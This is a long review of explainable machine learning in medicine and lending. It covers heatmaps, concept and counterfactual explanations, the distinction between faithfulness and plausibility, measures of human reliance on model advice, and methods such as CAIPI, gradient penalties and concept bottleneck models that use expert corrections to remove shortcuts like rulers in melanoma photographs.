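# Human feedback through explanations, and explanations adapted to their audience, in high-stakes machine learning

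## Explanations, the people who use them, and how their effect is measured

A machine learning model learns a pattern from past examples and applies it to new cases. Doctors, lenders and judges consult such models about whether a tumour is malignant, a borrower will repay or a defendant is dangerous, where a mistake does serious harm. Many of these models are opaque. A neural network uses millions of numerical weights to turn a photograph into a diagnosis, and nobody can tell the reason for the diagnosis by reading them. Researchers in explainable machine learning, often shortened to XAI, try to supply that reason. An explanation is information shown with a prediction to tell a person why the model made it.

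People who can see the reason for a prediction can object to the reason as well as to the prediction, and engineers can use these objections to change the model. A doctor, a pilot and a patient use predictions for different purposes, so a system may need to adapt the content, form or timing of an explanation to the person receiving it.

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole and a model flags it as melanoma, the cancer that causes most skin cancer deaths. The model's result comes with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is brightest where the image most influenced the result. The brightest patch is over a ruler placed beside the mole for scale. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) lists rulers and surgical skin marks among the features that can correlate with a melanoma diagnosis without being evidence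 for it. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it is called a shortcut.

People can also give information back to the model. If the mole really is a melanoma, the dermatologist will agree with the label, but confirming it would not teach the model to ignore the ruler. The dermatologist can instead provide an explanation correction, which is a statement that part of the explanation is wrong, given in a form that engineers can use to change the model, such as a line drawn around the ruler. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that use such feedback, including explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects both the label and the explanation and the model is updated on both.

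### Kinds of explanation

The heatmap is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input (a pixel, a word, a lab value) contributed to the prediction. Grad-CAM, a common source of heatmaps, uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes. LIME and SHAP use sampling, which records how the output changes across many altered versions of the case without using the model's internals. LIME then fits a simple model to those outputs and derives the scores from it. Sampling works on any model, including one that uses tables of patient data, but Teso and colleagues warn that it takes more computing time and that random variation can make the explanation less clear.

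Attributions have a more basic weakness: they show which part of an image influenced the model, but not why. If a heatmap highlights a red sports car, the model may have responded to the car, to its being a sports car, or to the red. A dermatologist who sees a suspicious streak in the highlighted area will naturally assume that the streak was the reason, and may be wrong. Even so, the systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable skin cancer tools.

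Another approach is to show similar past cases, which is appealing because doctors already reason from cases. Some models classify an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images, so the explanation is the matching image. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used such a model to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound scan. For example, the explanation for an estimate of about 30 weeks is a similar 30-week scan from the training set.

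A concept is a property people have a name for. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* describes a system that first predicts concepts such as asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours, and then bases the diagnosis on them. Chanda and colleagues built a similar system, which checks for a list of characteristics that dermatologists use, reports melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma characteristics, and outlines where on the mole it found each one. A dermatologist can dispute a finding of "irregular border" in a way that nobody can dispute a highlighted area on a heatmap. However, experts usually have to do the work of defining the concepts and labelling images with them beforehand.

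Counterfactual explanations describe what would need to be different for the prediction to change. For example, the model would have called a mole benign if it had an even border and a single colour. These explanations suit loan applications, where the change might be a higher income. They are harder to make for medical images because a generative model has to produce the altered image, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that such models give few guarantees of a clinically plausible result.

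Finally, a large language model can explain a prediction in ordinary language. The explanation may come from the model that made the prediction (a self-explanation) or from a separate one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used a separate model in one condition of its experiment. ChatGPT was given a review and the verdict that it was genuine or deceptive, and was asked to explain the verdict in under 50 words. A model asked to do this will write a fluent paragraph whatever the verdict was based on.

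### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation might convince a reader and still be false as an account of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They worry about a case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

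Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing an explanation's faithfulness by asking experts whether it looks right or by checking whether people decide better with it. Experts can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a good reason. Against the second test, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

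A better test changes the model's input. Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that the heatmap marked as important and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output barely changes, those pixels were not important. The result is a matter of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it has to be, because any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out.

The evidence on language-model explanations is disputed. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human approval may favour pleasing explanations over faithful ones, and notes that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that existing tests suit these models badly, partly because the same question can produce a different answer and explanation on each run. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models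 predicted how a language model would behave on related inputs. Seeing its self-explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones it fixed roughly a third of the errors. This suggests that the explanations carry information about the model's behaviour, but it does not show that they describe its computation.

A person making a single decision may not need a faithful explanation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. If a model reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path, however the model found it. A heatmap on a mole doesn't let anyone check the diagnosis this way. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the general claim, arguing that an explanation can also help indirectly, through its correlation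 with the prediction and the other features of the case. Neither argument justifies an unfaithful explanation when the purpose is to correct the model, because a dermatologist who crosses out a ruler that the model never used doesn't correct any error in the model.

### Who the explanation is for

The most useful starting point is a typology by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, which sorts people by their role around a system. Applied to the melanoma model, it gives roughly this:

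- Developers ("creators") want to improve the model, so they need to find errors and shortcuts across many images.
- Auditors ("examiners") test the system for safety and compliance, or investigate after something has gone wrong. In Britain this might be the General Medical Council.
- The clinician has to decide what to do about this mole, today. Tomsett and colleagues split the job between an "operator", who feeds the system and reads its output, and an "executor", who makes the decision; in a clinic one person is often both.
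- The affected person ("decision-subject") is the patient, who may want to understand the decision, challenge it or change it.
- "Data-subjects" are the earlier patients whose images trained the model. They may want to know how their data affect its output, or what deleting them would do.

The boundaries between these roles are not sharp. Tomsett and colleagues did not fully agree on whether the doctor or the patient is the executor, since the patient has the last word on treatment. They also define "operator" much more broadly than is usual in aviation and industry, where it means someone who runs a safety-critical system in real time, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a plant operator. The narrower sense is the one that matters for explanations, because these people may have only seconds to read one.

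*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches explanation methods to roles. It recommends gradient-based attributions for developers and auditors, and counterfactuals for auditors, affected people and professionals who use a model's output, such as doctors. These are design proposals, and a person's role is only a rough guide to what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role-based schemes treat roles as fixed and confuse expertise with need. For example, an auditor with little machine learning background may still want the case-by-case detail that such schemes reserve for developers.

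### Measuring what an explanation does to a decision

Asking people whether they trust a system measures an attitude, which is only loosely related to reliance, the behaviour of moving one's decision towards the model's advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on a system correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

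When the answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates a foetus's age at 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220, and settles on 213, they have moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model's estimate. The weight of advice is therefore 13/20, or 0.65, which is also the average Nicolson and colleagues found among their ten clinicians when they saw the model's estimate without an explanation. A value of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the model's. A negative value means that they moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means that they moved past it. Because the formula divides by the difference between the first estimate and the model's, it is unreliable when the two are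 nearly the same, so Nicolson and colleagues left out cases where they were less than a week apart.

The formula does not take the true age into account. If the foetus is 225 days old, moving from 200 to 213 cut the error from 25 days to 12. If it is 205 days old, the same move raised the error from 5 days to 8. Nicolson and colleagues therefore check whether the model's estimate or the person's initial estimate was closer to the true age. Reliance is appropriate if the person moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer, or did not move towards it when it was not. Moving towards it when it was no closer is overreliance, and failing to move towards it when it was closer is underreliance.

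For yes-or-no decisions such as melanoma or benign, the informative cases are those where person and model first disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes, given here with "underreliance" for what it calls incorrect self-reliance:

| First decision | Model's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
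| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

If both said melanoma from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. This is why most experiments record a decision before showing the model's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 did so. (Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, a real limit on what they can say about doctors or pilots.)

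Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's advice when their first decision was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their first decision when it was right and the advice was wrong. One ratio can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting good advice than feature-based explanations did, but worse at rejecting bad advice than no explanation did.

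The same concern applies to decision quality, which is how often, or by how much, the final decision is right. A single accuracy figure mixes cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so an explanation that simply makes people follow the model more often will look good whenever the model is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the value of separating these cases. Adding explanations raised its overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people became no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

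Confidence needs a separate check for calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Dermatologists who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. An explanation that raises confidence without changing accuracy, as happened with the clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, can make calibration worse if people were already at least as confident as their accuracy justified.

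### Why more reliance is not better decisions

Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that the same level of reliance on advice can lead to very different accuracy. Their participants judged 12 loan applications with advice that was right on 8 and wrong on 4. A participant who follows the advice 8 times and overrides it 4 times has a reliance of 66.7%. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the 4 wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override 4 of the right ones, because they then also follow all 4 wrong ones.

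Appropriate reliance is a better target, but it also has problems. Under the usual definition, whether reliance was appropriate depends on how the choice turned out. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications with identical advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the advice was then appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. They prefer to ask whether the person followed the model when it was *expected* to do better. Good reliance also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In another of their examples, a model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell exactly when it is right. Avery and Blake both rely on the model almost perfectly, yet Avery's accuracy rises only from 80% alone to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

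*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of error in how people rely on a model. It defines reliance as the probability of following the model when it and the person disagree, and compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the choice with the higher expected score. People lose some points by following the model too often or too rarely overall. This loss is measured as the points the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the model exactly as often as the person did. The remaining gap between that constrained ideal and the person's actual score is "discrimination loss", the points lost by following the model on the wrong cases. Telling dermatologists how accurate the model is may fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires helping them judge whether the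 model is wrong about the particular mole they are examining.

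## Correcting which inputs a model relies on

Explanatory interactive learning turns objections such as the dermatologist's complaint about the ruler into changes in the model. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe it as a loop, which runs roughly like this:

1. The software selects a case, at random or because the model is unsure about it.
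2. The model predicts a label.
3. An explanation method such as Grad-CAM or LIME shows which parts of the case contributed to the prediction.
4. A person checks the label and the explanation, and corrects whichever is wrong.
5. The software revises the model using the corrections, then selects another case.

The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget for people's time runs out. Much of the loop comes from active learning, an older technique in which software picks the cases most worth labelling so that experts label fewer. Active learning collects only labels, which a training algorithm can use directly, but a line drawn around a ruler has to be translated first. Researchers have found two main ways to do this. They can add training examples in which the ruler is no longer informative, or change the loss, which is the quantity that training is designed to reduce.

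### Turning a correction into training examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, took the first route with an algorithm called CAIPI. (It uses LIME for its explanations, and caipirinhas contain limes.) CAIPI sorts each round into one of three cases:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The person has nothing to correct.
- **Wrong for the wrong reasons.** The person supplies the correct label, as in active learning. CAIPI assumes that the explanation must be wrong too and does not ask about it.
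- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The label is correct but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, and the person marks the irrelevant parts.

The third case is the reason the algorithm exists. A fourth combination, a wrong diagnosis with the heatmap in a sensible place, has no category of its own. The correction is the set of components that have a non-zero weight in the LIME explanation but that the person believes are irrelevant. For each of these components, CAIPI makes *c* copies of the case, keeps the label, and alters the component. If the person marks two components and *c* is 5, the training set gains ten examples.

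CAIPI can alter the component by randomising it, switching it to another value, or copying the value from another training case of the same class. Copying looks risky when the component is a shortcut. If most melanoma photographs contain a ruler, a patch copied from another melanoma photograph will probably contain one too.

A small example shows why the copies work. Suppose a model receives two facts about each mole: whether its border is irregular (+1) or smooth (−1), and whether a ruler is present (+1) or absent (−1). In the training set every melanoma has an irregular border and a ruler, and every benign mole has neither. The model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability of melanoma with the logistic function. Two possible models are:

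| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on border, weight on ruler | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Irregular border, ruler | 88% | 88% |
| Smooth border, no ruler | 12% | 12% |
| Irregular border, no ruler | 50% | 88% |

The training set contains only the first two kinds of mole, so training on its labels does not favor Model B. The last row is a CAIPI copy of a melanoma image with the ruler removed and the melanoma label kept. Only Model A does badly on this new training example, so retraining shifts weight from the ruler to the border. If the random draw leaves the ruler in place, the copy does not help correct the model, which is one reason to make several copies.

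Teso and Kersting tested this on 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. They put a square patch in a random corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training images but was random in the test images. Without corrections, a simple neural network classified 48% of the test images correctly. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three or five raised it to about 85%. The experiment tests the translation step more than the whole loop, because a program supplied perfect corrections for every training image.

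A second experiment did use the loop, and the effect of the corrections depended on the classifier. The images followed two colour rules at once, so the labels did not determine which rule to learn, and the simulated corrections favoured one of them. The corrections steered a classifier that tends to use few features towards that rule, but had little effect on a similar classifier that spreads its weight over many features.

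Teso and Kersting also tested what people conclude from watching a model's explanations. They showed 17 undergraduates a system learning to classify 3-by-3 grids of black and white squares, where the true rule was that both top corners must be white. The students saw three sessions with identical predictions, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 believed the system had learned the correct rule. With explanations that settled on the top corners, 11 did, and with explanations that never settled on them, 2 did.

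That group was very small, and the students corrected nothing. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues ran a larger version in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), with 106 people who each saw only one kind of session. Wrong explanations again lowered trust, but correct explanations did not produce a significantly higher overall trust score than no explanations. The evidence that wrong explanations lower trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that correct ones raise it.

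### Penalising the wrong inputs during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the training images alone and change the loss. For one training case it is:

L = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂xⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss, where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The term is therefore small when the model gives the true class a high probability.

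The second term contains the correction. Aⱼ is 1 if a person marked input j as irrelevant and 0 if not, so unmarked inputs add nothing. For each marked input, the term squares the gradient, which here measures how sensitive the model's log-probabilities are to that input. The term therefore penalizes a model for responding to marked inputs even when its answer is right. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θ. The two λs set the strength of each penalty.

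For a melanoma with a ruler in the example above, the first term is 0.13 for both models. The gradient for the ruler is its weight multiplied by (1 − 2p), where p is the probability of melanoma. The square of this gradient is 0.58 for Model A and 0 for Model B. The third term is slightly lower for Model A, the wrong model, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². Training would therefore drift towards Model A without the correction, and λ₁ must be large enough to reverse that.

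λ₁ is hard to choose. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out cases, but if the held-out melanomas have rulers too, this favors values that let the model rely on the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger penalty outweighed the labels, and the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

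They also chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. In a clear-cut case it should be small, since a slight change to the mole should not alter the diagnosis.

Their main test used handwritten digits with a grey decoy square in one corner, which worked like the clothing patches. The uncorrected network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the network matched the 96% it reached on ordinary digits. People may not need to mark every image. On a toy colour task, marking about 5% of the examples was enough to switch the model from one rule to another, and 0.2% was enough when every training batch included some marked examples.

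With the penalty, unlike CAIPI's counterexamples, nobody has to decide what to put in place of the ruler. But the penalty only works on models with gradients, which rules out some common models for tabular data, while counterexamples work with any model. Ross and colleagues also propose a version for when nobody has marked any inputs, in which they train a model, penalise the inputs it used most, train another, and let an expert choose among the results. On the decoy digits, one repetition was enough to remove the effect of the squares.

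A doctor can use the mask to mark an input as irrelevant, but not to indicate that the model has the direction of its effect wrong. Ross and colleagues open with a model for pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with a *lower* risk of returning to hospital, because patients with asthma had received better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would remove this false reassurance, but the model would then ignore a real warning sign, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

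### A network that relied on the gel under the leaf

Schramowski and colleagues found a shortcut that, unlike those in the decoy experiments, researchers had not planted. It was in 2,410 images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some of which had a fungal disease called Cercospora leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel, under a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. A neural network told infected from healthy discs with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes).

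The network's performance was suspiciously good, since only about half the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network identified infected leaf discs by the gel under them, even when the spots were visible. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaf discs.

A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The team therefore made a mask for each image, covering everything except the leaf. They then retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of on the pixels. The heatmaps shifted to the leaf, often to individual spots, and accuracy fell to 95%.

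To find out which network was better, the team needed test images without the telltale gel. They had none, so they replaced the background in the existing ones:

| Test images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The corrected network scores worse only on images where the gel still indicates the class. A hospital that compared two such models on its own archive could easily mistake the corrected one for the worse model and keep the one that relies on the shortcut.

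The same correction did not work on ordinary colour images of the leaves. The team tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but the network never ignored the background completely. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images do not record. For a penalty to correct a network, the data must contain relevant features that the network can use instead.

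### Six methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues compared six correction methods on decoy digits, decoy clothing and real photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches next to some lesions are a known shortcut. Four methods penalise explanations that highlight marked regions, and they differ in the kind of explanation they use. The fifth rewards the model when its Grad-CAM heatmap highlights the right region, and the sixth uses CAIPI's counterexamples. The comparison used ready-made masks instead of human corrections. The table shows accuracy on the test images.

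| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM (Schramowski and colleagues) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
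| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The gradient penalty restored the network's accuracy on the decoy digits to 98.8%, the same as when it was trained on digits without decoys. No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions.

That second result is hard to interpret. Friedrich and colleagues removed the photographs with patches from the test set, so the shortcut could not help. But a network that relies on patches when they are present may still do reasonably well on lesions without them, which would leave little room for improvement. They also suspected that the photographs contained other shortcuts. After they corrected for the patches, the heatmaps for some images highlighted dark corners that nobody had marked.

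Average accuracy can also hide an improvement. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) divided skin-lesion images into groups and reported accuracy on the model's worst group. The uncorrected model averaged 82.0% across groups but got 51.7% in its worst group. Ross and colleagues' penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 63.0% but lowered the average to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues think the penalised model had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the marked region.

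Friedrich and colleagues also ran a sanity check that more studies should copy. They gave each method an irrelevant correction, which marked a part of the image containing neither the digit nor the decoy. This should change nothing, and with the gradient penalty it changed accuracy by only 3.3 points, compared with 19.9 for a correct mark. The contextual decomposition method gained 17.8 points from the irrelevant mark and 18.2 from the correct one, so it was hardly using the person's correction.

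For most methods, marking only half of the decoy worked almost as well as marking all of it, though real annotators make messier mistakes. The exception was counterexamples, which gained 6.7 points instead of 20 because the half that remained in each copy still revealed the digit. Counterexamples also needed many more corrections than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen. Most of the methods, including these two, also worked when switched on only after a network had fully learned the shortcut, which is the usual situation when someone discovers a problem in a finished model.

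### Penalise wrong reasons or reward right ones?

The method that rewards the right region did not help on the decoy clothing, scoring 58.2% against 58.3% with no correction, probably because a network can earn the reward by responding to the shirt while still relying on the decoy. Schramowski and colleagues also make a practical argument for penalties, which is that experts often know that something is irrelevant before they know what is relevant. Nobody could say exactly where the evidence was in a leaf with no visible symptoms, but the physiologist was sure that it was not in the gel.

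Penalties have the opposite weakness. As the dark corners show, a model can still rely on another bad reason after one is ruled out. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that pointing out the right reason is much easier than listing every way a model could go wrong. They also argue that the gradients of the label loss and the explanation penalty can pull the model's weights in opposite directions, so that training makes little progress.

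Their alternative to the gradient penalty switches back and forth between two stages. The first trains the network on labels. The second shows it a copy of the image with everything blacked out except the part that a person marked as decisive, and adjusts one added layer so that the full image produces internal features similar to those from the blacked-out copy. In one test, they trained networks on 50 simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, and cats, which had round ones, then tested them on bare triangles and circles. Networks trained only on labels got 59% right, those with the gradient penalty 62%, and those with the two-stage method 77%. Across their small datasets, the gradient penalty rarely beat training on labels alone.

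I don't think this settles the matter, since the datasets were tiny and mostly synthetic.

 

Friedrich and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of feedback, so that a person can say where the evidence is and where it is not.

### When explanations disagree after a correction

Friedrich and colleagues checked the corrected networks with three kinds of explanation, regardless of which kind was used in training. Their "wrong reason" score is the share of the marked region that an explanation still highlights, so a lower score is better.

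| Images and training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits, no correction | 23% | 39% | 60% |
| Decoy digits, penalty on input gradients | 0% | 13% | 32% |
| Decoy digits, penalty on Grad-CAM | 12% | 2% | 33% |
| Skin lesions, no correction | 33% | 35% | 64% |
| Skin lesions, penalty on input gradients | 17% | 27% | 59% |
| Skin lesions, penalty on Grad-CAM | 12% | 1% | 35% |

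On the decoy digits, the gradient penalty removed the decoy completely from the input gradients, but LIME still highlighted about a third of it. As expected, each penalty worked best on the kind of explanation it penalised.

For the digits, accuracy helps to decide which explanation to believe. The corrected network did as well with misleading squares as a network that had never seen any, so it can hardly have relied on them much, and LIME was probably overstating their influence. For the skin lesions, accuracy doesn't help, because it did not change with the Grad-CAM penalty. The Grad-CAM score fell from 35% to 1%, but LIME still highlighted 35% of the patch. A dermatologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps would conclude that the network had stopped relying on the patch.

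The explanation used in training is therefore the worst one for checking the result. A different kind of explanation is a better check, and changing the shortcut itself is better still, as Schramowski and colleagues did when they replaced the gel. If adding or removing the patch changes the diagnosis, the model still uses the patch.

### Does the model change, or only the heatmap?

Ghitu and colleagues show that a gradient penalty can fall to zero while the model still relies on the input it was meant to ignore. A gradient describes only how the model responds to very small changes in a particular training image. Suppose a network's melanoma score jumps by 2 once more than half of a ruler is visible. If every training photograph shows either a whole ruler or none, slightly changing how much of the ruler is visible doesn't affect the score for any of them. The gradients for the ruler pixels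 are therefore all zero, and so is the penalty, although adding a whole ruler still raises the score by 2.

Their remedy is to penalise the largest gradient among images that differ from the training image only in the marked region, and by no more than a set distance. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so they approximate it by random sampling or a directed search, or calculate an upper limit on it. On the skin lesions, the sampling version reached 78.2% accuracy in the worst group, against 63.0% for the original penalty, and raised average accuracy to 87.3%. On the decoy digits and a set of plant images, the upper-limit version did best.

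Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, report less encouraging results for penalties in general. They placed clothing images on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background correlated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They compared methods that constrain the explanation, including a penalty on attributions outside the clothing, with methods that change the training images.

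Constraining the explanation increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images showing only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The improvement in the explanations also carried over poorly to LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image to see what changes. All these accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method using test images in which the shortcut was random, and a hospital may have no such images.

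The gains are far smaller than the 20 points or more in the decoy experiments, probably partly because the decoys revealed the label in every training image, which left more room for improvement. The gains also depended on the type of shortcut, because showing only the clothing removes a patch or a background but not a colour cast that also covers the clothing.

In one case, a combination of methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the clothing and moved the heatmaps onto it, but the heatmaps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the correction changed the heatmaps more than it changed the network. Before the correction, the heatmap accurately showed that the network relied on the patch. Afterwards it understated any remaining reliance, which is a problem because people use heatmaps to look for shortcuts.

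Classifiers that predict gender from photographs often rely on the objects around a person. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) applied CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two to 1,830 photographs of people labelled male or female. In place of human corrections, the study used outlines of the people and marked everything outside the outlines as irrelevant.

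The heatmaps generally improved. In the best CAIPI run, the score for how closely the highlighted area matched the person rose from 0.32 to 0.50, where 1 is an exact match, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. Most other runs lost accuracy too, though one CAIPI run reached 75.4%, a gain of about two images in a test set of 257. Correcting cases that the model got right with high confidence usually worked better than correcting cases it was unsure about, which is the reverse of the usual advice in active learning. This makes some sense, because the model can be right for the wrong reasons only in cases it gets right.

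Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors in the run with the best heatmaps, where women's share of the mistakes fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But the model misclassified more women and more men in that run. Misclassified women rose from about 14% to 18% of all test images, and misclassified men from about 12% to 16%.

The outlines around people also included their clothes, so a classifier that stopped relying on the background could still rely on a skirt or a tie. The outlines only mark where the evidence should come from, so they would not discourage the classifier from using a stereotype about clothing.

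## Correcting concepts inside a model

Some features that a model wrongly relies on are not confined to one part of an image. A dermatologist can draw a line around a ruler, but skin tone affects every pixel of skin, including the mole. Signs of a patient's sex can be just as spread out. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) mentions hair density and skin texture. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of a spread-out feature, the slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners.

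Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, tested the gradient penalty on a feature that covers the whole image. They brightened hand X-rays from one age group, and a network that estimates age from X-rays learned to use the brightness. The only accurate mask covered the whole image, so the penalty also discouraged the network from responding to the bones. The network got 49.8% of brightened X-rays right both before and after the correction.

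A person can object to a concept instead of a region of the image, for example by saying that skin tone should not matter or that a shape on an X-ray is not a bone spur. Engineers can act on this only if they know where the model represents the concept. They can build the model around named concepts, or search an ordinary network for the concept they want to remove.

### Grading a knee in two steps

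A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts first and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, such as an X-ray. One part of the model, g, turns x into a list of concept values, and another part, f, computes the prediction ŷ from that list alone. To build such a model, engineers give a layer of an ordinary network one neuron for each concept, and add a term to the loss that pushes each neuron towards the value an expert recorded for its concept.

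Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays. The label was the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts included narrowed joint space, bone spurs and calcification.

Suppose f multiplies the score for joint space narrowing by 0.6 and the score for bone spurs by 0.4, then adds the results. (The real f was a small neural network.) The model gives an X-ray a 1 for narrowing and a 3 for spurs, so it predicts a grade of 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. A radiologist looks at the concept scores, sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image, and sets the spur score to 0. The software runs f again with the corrected score, and the grade falls to 0.6.

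In the experiment, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The two-step design did not reduce accuracy here. Without corrections, the bottleneck models had errors of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network.

A program, not a radiologist, made these corrections, replacing the predicted values with the recorded ones in a fixed order. Koh and colleagues think a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would require studies with people. Knee grading is also a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On photographs of 200 bird species, the program corrected groups of related concepts in random order and had to correct several groups to produce a large gain.

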